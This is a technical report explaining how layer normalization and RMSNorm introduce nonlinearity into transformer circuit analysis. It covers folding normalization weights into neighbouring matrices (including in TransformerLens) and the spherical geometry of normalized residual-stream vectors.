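# Layer normalization as a source of nonlinearity in transformer circuit analysis

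## How normalization breaks a transformer's linear decomposition

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a score for every token that could come next. Layer normalization is a small operation, repeated throughout the network, that takes the list of numbers representing a token at that point and rescales it to a standard size before the next component uses it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced the operation in *Layer Normalization* (2016) to make training faster and more stable, and almost every large language model now includes it or a close variant.

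Layer normalization makes trained models harder to analyze. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, component by component. Much of this work looks for circuits, which are small sets of components whose interactions produce one particular behaviour. The search relies on splitting a transformer's output into a sum of separate contributions. Transformers consist largely of additions and matrix multiplications, which allow this split, but normalization is nonlinear and makes it inexact.

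### The output as a sum of contributions

A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later component adds its output. These components are attention heads, which move information between tokens' streams, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token's stream separately through a layer of neurons. Researchers call it reading when a component applies a matrix to the stream to get its input, and writing when it adds its output back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus every write so far.

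After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities. A matrix applied to a sum gives the same result as the matrix applied to each term separately, so if x is the embedding and c₁, c₂, … are the writes,

logits = W_U (x + c₁ + c₂ + …) = W_U x + W_U c₁ + W_U c₂ + …

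*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this sum as a way to find which components are responsible for a prediction. Each term is the amount by which one head or MLP raised or lowered each token's score. The paper's equation omits the normalization between the residual stream and the unembedding.

Heads and MLPs have their own nonlinearities, but only in known places. A head uses a softmax to compute how strongly it attends to each earlier token, then multiplies the information it picks up by one matrix, W_OV, which is a linear step. An analyst can record the attention weights on one run, hold them fixed, and treat the rest of the head as a matrix. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, so an analyst can't treat the whole MLP as a matrix. But the input to each neuron is a linear function of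 the stream, and the effect on the stream is linear in the neuron's output.

This makes it possible to trace contributions back through several components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the method for small transformers made of attention layers alone. Take a stripped-down case with two layers, one head in each, and ignore the movement between tokens, so that each head is just a matrix, W₁ or W₂. The stream after the first head is (I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix that stands for the stream carrying on unchanged. Multiplying out the whole model gives

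logits = W_U (I + W₂)(I + W₁) x = W_U x + W_U W₁ x + W_U W₂ x + W_U W₂ W₁ x

Each of the four terms is a path from the embedding to the logits, with a single product of matrices that an analyst can compute from the weights without running the model. The direct path, W_U x, skips both heads. W_U W₂ W₁ x passes through both, because the second head's input includes the first head's output.

In a one-layer model, the linear decomposition yields concrete predictions about behaviour. Elhage and colleagues turned each head into tables that show how attending to one token changes the odds of the next. Because a head stores this information in factored form, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". They found many such errors in the weights of real but tiny models. This kind of analysis depends on the paths through the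 model making separate contributions that add up.

### The formulas and where they sit

For a vector x with d coordinates, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and σ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication. Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Both μ and σ come from a single token's vector, so two tokens in the same sentence generally have different values of σ.

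Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) conjectured that LayerNorm's success comes from rescaling and that subtracting the mean contributes little. In its experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output when the mean of x is zero and their learned parameters match. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), RMSNorm has replaced LayerNorm in most open-weight language models released after 2023, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. This report uses "normalization scale" for the number a vector is divided by, whether that is σ or the root mean square.

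The position of the operation matters as much as its formula. In the original transformer, normalization came after each addition to the stream ("post-norm"), so the stream itself was rescaled again and again and was never a plain running sum. Most later models use pre-norm, in which each block runs as follows:

1. Normalize a copy of the stream, feed the copy to the attention heads, and add their output to the unnormalized stream.
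2. Normalize a copy of the updated stream, feed the copy to the MLP, and add its output to the unnormalized stream.

Pre-norm models also normalize once after the last block, just before the unembedding. Designers switched from post-norm to pre-norm to make training more stable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models start out with large gradients near the output and need a warm-up period of very small learning rates. One such model, trained to translate German to English, scored 8.45 on the standard BLEU measure without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. According to *KiteNorm* (2026), many large-scale implementations have since used pre-norm. Other arrangements remain in use, and the 16 pretrained models covered in *LayerRoPE* (2026) include post-norm designs and "peri-norm"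 ones, which normalize a component's output as well as its input.

Pre-norm makes circuit analysis easier than post-norm does, because the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the component outputs. But each component takes a normalized version of that sum as input.

### Only the division is nonlinear

LayerNorm is easier to understand as four operations in sequence than as one. A function is linear if applying it to a sum gives the sum of its results for each term, and scaling the input scales the output by the same factor.

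| Step | Operation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | subtract the mean μ from every coordinate | linear: multiplication by a fixed matrix |
| Division | divide every coordinate by σ | nonlinear: σ depends on the whole vector |
| Gain | multiply coordinate i by γᵢ | linear: multiplication by a diagonal matrix |
| Bias | add β | a constant, the same for every input |

Centring is linear, even though the mean depends on the input. The mean is a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates, so subtracting it is the same as multiplying by the matrix I − (1/d)J, where J is the d-by-d matrix of ones. Elhage and colleagues describe this step as removing a single dimension from the space. Neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the centring, the gain and the bias without changing the model's output. After that, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both only divide by one number, which is why *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm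 by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) treats the two together.

A small example shows what the division does. Take the vector (1, 3, 5, 7), with the gain set to 1 and the bias to 0. The mean is 4, so centring gives (−3, −1, 1, 3). The squares of these numbers add up to 20, their average is 5, and the standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.236. Dividing gives

(−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34)

Doubling the input to (2, 6, 10, 14) doubles both the centred vector and the standard deviation, which becomes 4.472. The output therefore stays the same, whereas a linear function's output would double.

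Normalization also doesn't preserve sums. Suppose the original vector is the sum of two components' outputs, a = (1, 1, 5, 5) and b = (0, 2, 0, 2). Normalizing them separately gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which add up to (−2, 0, 0, 2). Normalizing the original vector gives a different result.

Centring a and b and dividing each by the scale of the sum, 2.236, gives shares that add up correctly, but a's share then depends on b. The shares are (−0.89, −0.89, 0.89, 0.89) for a and (−0.45, 0.45, −0.45, 0.45) for b. If the second component writes 2b instead of b, the scale rises to 2.828 and the entries of a's share shrink from 0.89 to 0.71 in size, even though the first component still writes a. If the second component writes nothing, the entries of a's share grow to 1 in size.

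The same holds for any number of writes. With centring, gain and bias out of the way, a component that reads the stream receives

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/σ

The numerator is the sum that circuit analysis needs. The denominator is the square root of an average that, multiplied out, contains the dot product of every write with every other write. So a component can influence a later one either by writing something the later one reads or by changing the size of the stream, which rescales everything the later one reads. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that through this second route each component affects almost every component downstream of it. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject in interpretability research, has 25 normalizations, two in each of its 12 blocks and a final one before the unembedding.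 The output of a head in the first block affects 24 of them.

In the two-head model from above, with the scales put back in, the path expansion becomes

logits = W_U x/σ_f + W_U W₁ x/(σ₁σ_f) + W_U W₂ x/(σ₂σ_f) + W_U W₂ W₁ x/(σ₁σ₂σ_f)

where σ₁, σ₂ and σ_f are the scales at the first head, the second head and the unembedding. The matrix products are the same as before, and the four terms still add up to the right answer. They are no longer independent, however. The second scale depends on what the first head wrote, and the final scale depends on everything, so the size of the direct path W_U x/σ_f changes when either head changes, even though that path goes through neither of them. Nor can anyone read a path's strength from the weights alone, because the divisors exist only once the model has run on some particular text.

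### Why batch normalization would cause no such problem

Normalization does not always break linearity. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them for each coordinate separately, across many training examples. During training, these statistics vary from batch to batch. After training, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training data, so the layer becomes a constant linear map plus a constant shift. The linear part of the output then splits into a separate piece for each write in the input sum, and an analyst can multiply the layer into the neighbouring weights instead of analysing it separately.

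Ba and colleagues made the same distinction, writing that layer normalization "is not a re-parameterization of the original neural network." Batch normalization with fixed statistics is one, because the original network could have computed the same function with other weights. They also counted it as an advantage that layer normalization performs the same computation at test time as in training, but this means that the division remains when researchers interpret the trained network.

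Language models use layer normalization for practical reasons. Batch statistics are awkward for sequences of varying length, and Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalization performs worse in language-model transformers because the statistics shift between training and use. Elhage and colleagues suggested it might be worth training transformers with batch normalization anyway, to avoid layer normalization's nonlinearity.

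### How the 2021 framework set normalization aside

Most of the vocabulary above comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, whose treatment of normalization became the default. Its list of simplifications near the start includes "We also ignore layer normalization." Elhage and colleagues called removing MLP layers a very substantive change, and listed ignoring layer normalization and dropping biases among the more superficial ones. Their actual models applied layer normalization each time a layer read from the residual stream.

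They gave two reasons. The first was that layer normalization merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". The second was that they expected batch normalization could replace it, though they did not test this in the paper.

An appendix gives the details of the first argument. Everything in layer normalization except the division is a fixed affine map (a matrix plus a constant), which can be folded into the neighbouring parameters. The division multiplies a token's vector by a single number, and multiplication by a number commutes with every matrix on a path, so it can be moved to the front. The appendix therefore describes each normalization as a "variable reweighting" of the paths through it. It notes one drawback, which is that paths crossing different layers are divided by different numbers, as in the formula for two heads above, so their sizes are hard to compare.

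They also found that normalization poses no difficulty at the first attention layer. In their models, the stream entering that layer contains only the token embedding, because positional information is added elsewhere. The normalization scale therefore depends only on the token, so they could normalize each row of the vocabulary table once, in advance, and then ignore that layer's normalization. Their skip-trigram tables for one-layer models use this method.

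The reweighting argument is correct for a single run of the model, where the paths add up exactly given the scales that occurred. But most questions in circuit analysis are about how the output would change if a head wrote nothing, or wrote what it writes on a different prompt. Such a change also alters the scales, and therefore the weights on all the other paths. The appendix does not estimate how large that effect is.

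*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, still follows this convention five years later. It omits normalization from its equations "for simplicity" and cites the 2021 framework as justification. It says that for a fixed input, layer normalization is "well approximated" by an affine transformation with a scalar factor. In fact, the two are identical for a fixed input, and the affine transformation becomes an approximation only when the same scalar is used for a different input.

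Researchers who compute attributions face the problem more directly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, states that the standard deviation step makes it impossible to attribute an effect to each linear component. The study therefore treats the standard deviation as a constant, as most of the field does.

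### Three complaints

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the framework, described attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an internal activation for its value on another prompt. He warned that normalization can make this estimate inaccurate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* repeated the warning, jokingly calling it "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm."

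Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorted the reasons into three groups.

A direction in the residual stream does not translate directly into a change in the logits, because the final normalization comes between them. The vectors a and b from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose some token's row of the unembedding is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Its product with b is zero, so by the simple sum b contributes nothing to that token's logit. Yet the logit is 3.58 with both writes in the stream and 4 without b. b lowers the logit by enlarging the stream, so that normalization scales down a's contribution more, and a method that looks only at directions would miss this effect. The same objection applies to any technique that applies the unembedding to part of the stream, and to attribution patching.

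Another complaint about layer normalization is that the model can be split into separate paths only by approximating. In practice, researchers hold the normalization scale fixed, and Heimersheim cites several prominent papers that do this. How much this distorts the analysis is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a head that makes up a small part of the residual stream and an MLP that makes up a large part.

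The last complaint is that nobody knew whether normalization contributes to a trained model's computation. Heimersheim pointed to toy networks that performed nontrivial computation with layer normalization as their only nonlinearity, and to evidence that language models may use the final normalization to regulate their confidence. To the extent that a model does use the division this way, an analysis that holds the scale constant leaves out part of the mechanism. If normalization is instead only a leftover from training, a constant could replace the scale with little effect on the model.

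## Folding normalization weights into neighbouring matrices

An analyst can fold LayerNorm's gain and bias into the matrices that read from the residual stream, and its centring into the matrices that write to it. Only the fourth operation, division, has to stay in place. Folding doesn't change the model's predictions, so many researchers do it before they look at any weights.

### Moving the gain and bias into the readers

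Let n(x) = (x − μ)/σ be the centred and divided vector. In a pre-norm model, the step after normalization is always multiplication by a matrix. It may be the unembedding, an MLP's input matrix, or one of the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values. (The dot product of a query and a key sets how strongly a head attends, and the values are the information it moves.) If W is this matrix and b its bias, the result is

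W(γ ⊙ n(x) + β) + b

Multiplying coordinate-wise by γ is the same as multiplying by diag(γ), the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Expanding the bracket therefore gives

(W diag(γ)) n(x) + (Wβ + b)

We can fold the normalization gain γ and bias β into the next linear layer by replacing its weight matrix W with W diag(γ) and its bias b with Wβ + b. Multiplying W by diag(γ) scales column i of W by γᵢ. RMSNorm has no β, so b stays the same.

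One normalization usually feeds several matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices of every head in an attention layer, and all of them need the same edit. Some models also lack a bias to which Wβ can be added. GPT-Neo, for instance, has biases in its LayerNorms but none on its queries, keys and values. In TransformerLens, an open-source library that many interpretability researchers use to load and inspect models, the folding code in the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module first creates zero biases in such cases and then adds Wβ to them. At the unembedding, W_Uβ adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each vocabulary token's logit, whatever the text.

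### Moving the centring into the writers

Let M = I − (1/d)J be the centring matrix from the previous section. The stream is a sum and M is linear, so

Mx = Mx₀ + Mc₁ + Mc₂ + …

where x₀ is the embedding. Subtracting the mean from the total is the same as subtracting it from every term. Each write has the form W_out h + b_out, where h stands for the activations inside the component. Replacing W_out with MW_out and b_out with Mb_out makes every write have mean zero. The token embeddings, and any position embeddings that the model adds to the stream, need the same treatment.

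This edit leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose that at some depth the edited stream is Mx where the original was x. The two have the same centred vector and the same standard deviation, so n(Mx) = n(x), and the next component receives the same input as before. It computes the same h but writes Mc instead of c, so the new stream is M(x + c). The same argument applies to each later component, up to the unembedding.

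For a vector with mean zero, the standard deviation equals the root mean square. LayerNorm on the edited stream is therefore RMSNorm without a gain. The edited stream loses its component along the all-ones direction.

The TransformerLens notes, *further comments*, describe one more simplification. Because n(x) always has mean zero, adding the same number to every entry in a row of the reading matrix does not change the output, so the analyst can also subtract each row's mean.

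The remaining division can also be folded into the weights if the scale is constant, as it is in the retrained models from *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026).

### A worked example

Take the stream (1, 3, 5, 7) from the previous section, which is the sum of the writes a = (1, 1, 5, 5) and b = (0, 2, 0, 2). Suppose the normalization has gain γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and bias β = (0, 1, 0, −1), and that a neuron then reads the result with weights w = (1, −1, 2, 3) and a bias of 5. Without folding, the calculation runs as follows:

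1. Centring and dividing by 2.236 gives (−1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342).
2. The gain turns this into (−2.683, −0.447, 0.224, 1.342).
3. The bias turns it into (−2.683, 0.553, 0.224, 0.342).
4. The dot product with w is −1.764, and adding 5 gives 3.236.

Folding the gain multiplies w by γ, which gives (2, −1, 1, 3). The dot product of w and β is −4, so the new bias is 5 − 4 = 1. The centred writes, (−2, −2, 2, 2) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), add up to (−3, −1, 1, 3), whose root mean square is again 2.236. The dot product of this sum with the folded weights is 5, and 5/2.236 + 1 = 3.236, as before.

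The folded version also splits the 3.236 into 6/2.236 = 2.683 from the first write, −1/2.236 = −0.447 from the second, and a constant 1.

An analyst who used the raw weights would get the sign of the second write's effect wrong. The dot product of w and b is 4, so b would appear to raise the neuron's input, but it actually lowers it. The error comes from b's mean, which is 1. Since the entries of w add up to 5, the mean contributes 5 to the dot product, and normalization removes all of that contribution.

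### Comparable weights and free rotation

Before folding, the size of an individual weight means little. Doubling both γᵢ and βᵢ and halving column i of every matrix that reads through that normalization changes the weights but not the function the model computes. *further comments* therefore concludes that "it never makes sense to think of W and w_ln as separate objects", where w_ln is the gain. Each normalization also has its own gain, so the same coordinate can have one scale for a neuron in block 3 and another for a neuron in block 9. Once the gains are folded into the weights, all matrices that read through a normalization take their input in the same coordinates, and an analyst can compare them.

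Folding also corrects the matrix products used in path analysis. To find how strongly a head's output drives a later neuron, researchers multiply the head's output matrix by the neuron's input weights. In the original model, the correct product is W_in diag(γ) M W_out, where diag(γ) applies the gain and M does the centring. The product W_in W_out omits both. After folding, the product of the model's two matrices includes both and omits only the division by the scale.

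The folded model also allows the analyst to rotate the whole stream. A rotation matrix Q preserves lengths, so RMS(Qx) = RMS(x), and therefore

Qx/RMS(Qx) = Q(x/RMS(x))

If every matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes QW_out and every matrix that reads from it becomes WQᵀ, where Q is a rotation, the rotations cancel and the logits stay the same. This works only after folding, because a gain stretches particular coordinates, and stretching before a rotation generally gives a different result from stretching after it. Centring also removes the component along the all-ones direction, which most rotations move.

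Model compression uses this freedom to rotate. SliceGPT, a 2024 pruning method, established the invariance for transformers. It uses a rotation to line up the less important directions with individual coordinates, then shrinks the language model by deleting the corresponding rows and columns of its matrices. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLF-Q*, used rotation for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. A few coordinates with very large values make quantization inaccurate, and a suitable rotation spreads these values over all coordinates.

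They converted image-recognition transformers from LayerNorm to RMSNorm exactly, by the steps above, and then rotated them. With 3-bit numbers, adding the rotations to the rest of their method raised ViT-B's accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark from 73.60% to 78.18%, and all seven models improved. The figures don't isolate the effect of rotating the stream, because the method also rotates vectors inside the attention heads.

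At 8 bits, Sun and colleagues' version of the model ViT-S ran about 15% faster than a competing method's. They suggest that the simpler normalization also helps speed, but the likelier cause is an activation function in the MLPs that needs less computation. Swin-S received the same activation function but kept LayerNorm, and it still gained about 14%.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

TransformerLens offers folding together with three related edits:

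| Setting | Edit | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | moves gain and bias into the readers | none on the output |
| center_writing_weights | subtracts the mean from every write | none on the output; the stream loses its mean |
| center_unembed | subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the unembedding | shifts all logits equally; probabilities stay the same |
| fold_value_biases | moves the heads' value biases into the layer's output bias | none on the output |

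Centring the unembedding makes the logits average to zero, whereas the centring in LayerNorm applies to the coordinates of the residual stream. A component that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, and centring the unembedding reduces its contribution to each logit to zero.

Folding the layer norm bias β into the value matrix can create a value bias, W_Vβ. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so this bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to. Moving that vector to the layer's output bias leaves only the part of each head's output that depends on the text.

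For RMSNorm models, the user has to turn off bias folding and centring. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the mean of what a layer writes to the residual stream affects both the vector and its scale, and removing that mean would change the output.

Until 2026, TransformerLens folded and centred weights by default whenever it loaded a model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for processing. The old loader still processes weights by default, so the same analysis can give different numbers with the new one. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processing for direct logit attribution, which measures each component's contribution to a logit, because raw weights give wrong attributions. It recommends raw weights when the logits must match the original model's. Processed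 logits differ mostly because the unembedding is centred, since folding alone changes them only by rounding error.

### Where folding fails or needs care

Folding works when the gain comes after the normalizing division and directly before a matrix, which isn't the case in some architectures. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* lists OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 among the models that apply RMSNorm after attention and after the MLP. If y is the output of one of these components before normalization, the component adds γ ⊙ y/RMS(y) to the residual stream. Folding γ back into the output matrix would change RMS(y) and therefore the result. Folding it forward into the next matrix that reads from the stream fails too, because that matrix also receives the outputs of other components, which this γ didn't scale. An analyst can still treat diag(γ)W_out as the component's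 writing matrix if they compute RMS(y) with the original W_out. The gain of the final normalization can be folded into the unembedding as usual. In peri-norm models, which normalize both the input and the output of each component, only the input gain can be folded.

In post-norm models such as BERT, the normalized vector is itself the residual stream, so the gain γ affects both the next component and the skip connection around it. The next component's input matrices can absorb γ, but the skip connection must then apply diag(γ) instead of the identity matrix. The matrices that write to the stream can still absorb the centring, because the next LayerNorm would remove the mean of their output anyway.

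Another obstacle is normalization inside attention heads. Qwen3, OLMoE, Apertus and OLMo 2 apply RMSNorm to queries and keys before taking their dot product. The gain on the block's input, where there is one, still folds into the query and key matrices. Let q and k be the resulting query and key, and γ_q and γ_k the gains that follow their normalization. Without position information, the attention score before the usual constant scaling is

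qᵀ diag(γ_q ⊙ γ_k) k / (RMS(q) RMS(k))

All four of these models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The rotation comes between the two gains, so in general they can't merge into one diagonal matrix. The matrix that governs attention depends on the distance between the tokens, as it does in any rotary model, and two divisors remain. Without the rotation, the gains would merge, and the resulting matrix could be folded into either the query or the key side if the divisors still came from the original q and k.

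Query and key normalization removes the effect of scaling the inputs to W_Q and W_K. In the three of these models that also normalize the block's input (Qwen3, OLMoE and Apertus), the scale of that first normalization therefore cancels out of the attention scores, apart from the small constant in the square root. It still affects the values, whose path has no extra normalization and folds normally.

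Many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Folding should apply the final gain only to the unembedding and the centring of writes only to the embedding, but editing a shared matrix changes both. Copying the matrix first solves this, because each copy can then be edited separately. TransformerLens makes such a copy for Cohere's models before it multiplies their unembedding by a constant. The model then needs memory for a second large matrix, and the folded embedding and unembedding are no longer equal.

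The format in which weights are stored can cause silent errors in folding, even when the algebra is simple. InternLM2 stores its query, key and value weights in one combined matrix, so the standard folding routine in TransformerLens would skip the attention layers without reporting a problem. The library therefore has separate code that folds this model and Phi-3 completely.

Swin, a family of image-recognition transformers, is hard to convert to RMSNorm for a different reason. At several points it joins the vectors of neighbouring image patches into one long vector and normalizes the result. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the whole long vector, whereas centred writes would subtract each patch's mean separately and lose the differences between those means. Sun and colleagues kept LayerNorm in these models. Its gain and bias can still be folded into the matrix that follows.

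The small constant ε under the square root causes no error as long as the folded model keeps it. The mean square of the centred stream equals the variance of the original one, so adding the same ε gives the same divisor, and rotation doesn't change this. If an analyst rescales the whole stream by a factor s, ε must be multiplied by s². In practice, ε hardly matters. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* that the smallest mean square in the language model Orion-14B was 84,000 times as large as ε.

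Low numerical precision matters more. Folding is mathematically exact, but a computer rounds the new weights, and 16-bit formats round coarsely. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because they send each token to only a few of their many MLPs, and a tiny error can change which MLPs are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in half precision, the logits of one such model, Mixtral, differed from the original's, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error. It suggests skipping the processing or using a more precise number format.

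Folding can also break tools that researchers trained on the original activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Whether it still works depends on which activations it uses:

- For a dictionary of the residual stream, folding the gain and bias changes nothing, because the stream stays the same. Centring the writes removes the mean, and any feature detector that responds to the mean will give different values. Leaving the writes uncentred avoids the problem.
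- For a dictionary of the normalized activations, the input changes from γ ⊙ n(x) + β to n(x). The feature detectors are readers like any other, so they can absorb γ and β exactly. To turn features back into activations, the analyst subtracts β and divides by γ, which works if no entry of γ is zero.

Tuned Lens, a tool that shows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, applies the final normalization itself. Its tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding turned off, because the tool would apply the gain twice if it were already folded into the unembedding.

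### Converting a language model without its biases

Yang and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm in Orion-14B so that the model would run in standard software for Llama models, which use RMSNorm. The exact conversion was unavailable because Llama models have no biases to absorb β. The team instead copied each gain, discarded each β and left the writes to the residual stream uncentred.

Skipping the centring added little error. At a typical normalization in Orion, the mean of the stream was at most 1% of its standard deviation for 99% of tokens. The figures were 1.2% for Pythia-12B and 4.6% for Falcon-7B. Nearly all of the error at each normalization came from the missing β.

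These errors accumulated over 40 layers and cut the model's average score on six benchmarks from 60.83 to 31.19. Its conversational answers got the lowest possible rating. Yang and colleagues then trained the converted model to reproduce the original's logits on about 123 million tokens of text. The training took four days on one GPU and brought the average back to 60.53.

They also compared shorter training runs on the chat version of the model, measuring the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. This divergence is zero when two models predict identically, so an exact fold would score zero apart from rounding error.

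| Starting point | KL before training | KL after 1,000 steps | Six-benchmark average after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied gains | 3.70 | 0.058 | 56.85 |
| Copied gains, centred writes | 4.04 | 0.054 | 58.02 |
| All gains set to 1 | 11.53 | 7.242 | 29.07 |

The original chat model averaged 58.93. Centring the writes did not bring the untrained model closer to the original, because that version also lacked the biases. Setting the gains to 1 without changing the neighbouring matrices was much worse, and 1,000 steps of training did not repair it.

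In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained only the normalization gains, starting from the copied values. After 100 steps, the KL divergence fell from 4.03 to 0.27, so adjusting the gains can make up for much of the missing biases' effect.

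## The geometry of normalized representations

Once an analyst has folded the gain, bias and centring into neighbouring matrices, normalization only divides each vector by a number proportional to its length. Every component that reads from the residual stream therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length. This is one reason the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and it helps explain why many models build a very large vector at the first token of every text.

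### Spheres and ellipsoids

Write |x| for the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The root mean square of x is |x|/√d, so without its gain RMSNorm computes

x/RMS(x) = √d u, where u = x/|x|

The vector u has length 1 and points the same way as x, so RMSNorm maps every nonzero x to a point on the sphere of radius √d, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Vectors that differ only in length land on the same point. A neuron with folded weights w receives √d |w| cos θ, where θ, the angle between w and x, is the only quantity that varies from one input to the next.

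*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerNorm in similar terms, as removing the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), scaling the rest to length 1, and multiplying by √d. The outputs again lie on a sphere of radius √d, but with one dimension fewer, because their coordinates sum to zero. With three coordinates this sphere is a circle, and with two it is just the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In any number of dimensions, LayerNorm collapses a whole plane containing the direction (1, …, 1) to two opposite points, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows in an appendix.

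The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose half-axes point along the coordinates and have lengths √d |γᵢ|. The bias then moves the centre from zero to β. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, give the equation that every output z satisfies when no gain is zero:

(z₁ − β₁)²/γ₁² + … + (z_d − β_d)²/γ_d² = d

LayerNorm's outputs cover only a slice of this ellipsoid. Riechers (2024) showed in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* that the slice is perpendicular to (1, …, 1) before the gain and to (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d) after it. A neuron whose unfolded weights point in the second direction would receive the same number on every input.

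Riechers also notes that the small constant ε under the square root leaves the outputs slightly inside the surface. With the usual ε of 0.00001 and a variance of 1, they fall short of it by about 0.0005%. The gap is large only for vectors whose variance is close to ε.

### Most streams have almost no mean to remove

Centring would make LayerNorm behave differently from RMSNorm in practice if residual stream vectors had large means. To check whether they do, Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the angle between each vector and (1, …, 1) just before normalization. In four of the five LayerNorm models, all except GPT-2 XL, the angle averaged about 90 degrees with very little spread, so centring removed almost nothing. The angle also averaged about 90 degrees in the two RMSNorm models, Llama 2 7B and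 Llama 3 8B, although RMSNorm does not remove the mean.

They then trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the average angle between the vectors and the mean direction was about 90 degrees at every checkpoint, and the same was true for two randomly chosen directions. This is expected, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within a degree of perpendicular. The mean direction is therefore unremarkable, and the result is not evidence that training drives vectors away from it.

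The cosine of the angle between a vector and the all-ones vector equals the vector's mean divided by its root mean square. Yang and colleagues measured small means, which put the angle within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular for almost all tokens in Orion-14B, and within 2.6 degrees in Falcon-7B. In such models LayerNorm and RMSNorm do almost the same thing to a vector, apart from LayerNorm's bias. They don't in GPT-2 XL, where an analyst who skipped the centring would get both lengths and angles wrong.

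### Radial and sideways changes

To see how normalization responds to a small write, take the derivative of √d x/|x|. If x changes by a small step δ, its length changes by u · δ, so the gradient of |x| is u. The quotient rule then gives the matrix

J = √d (I/|x| − xuᵀ/|x|²) = (√d/|x|)(I − uuᵀ)

The matrix uuᵀ extracts the part of δ that lies along u. Subtracting it leaves only the part at right angles to the stream. This formula therefore has two consequences:

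- A change along the radial direction has no effect on the output.
- A sideways change reaches the output multiplied by √d/|x|, which is 1/RMS(x), so doubling the length of the stream halves the effect.

For LayerNorm, the same formula applies to the centred vector, with the centring matrix M in place of I. If the gain has not been folded into the weights that follow, it multiplies the result by diag(γ).

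The centred vector from the earlier examples, (−3, −1, 1, 3), has length 4.47. Adding (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3) makes it 10% longer but does not change the normalized vector. Adding (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1), which is just as long but perpendicular to the stream, moves the normalized vector by about 0.2. If the stream were ten times as long, adding the same vector would move the normalized vector by only 0.02.

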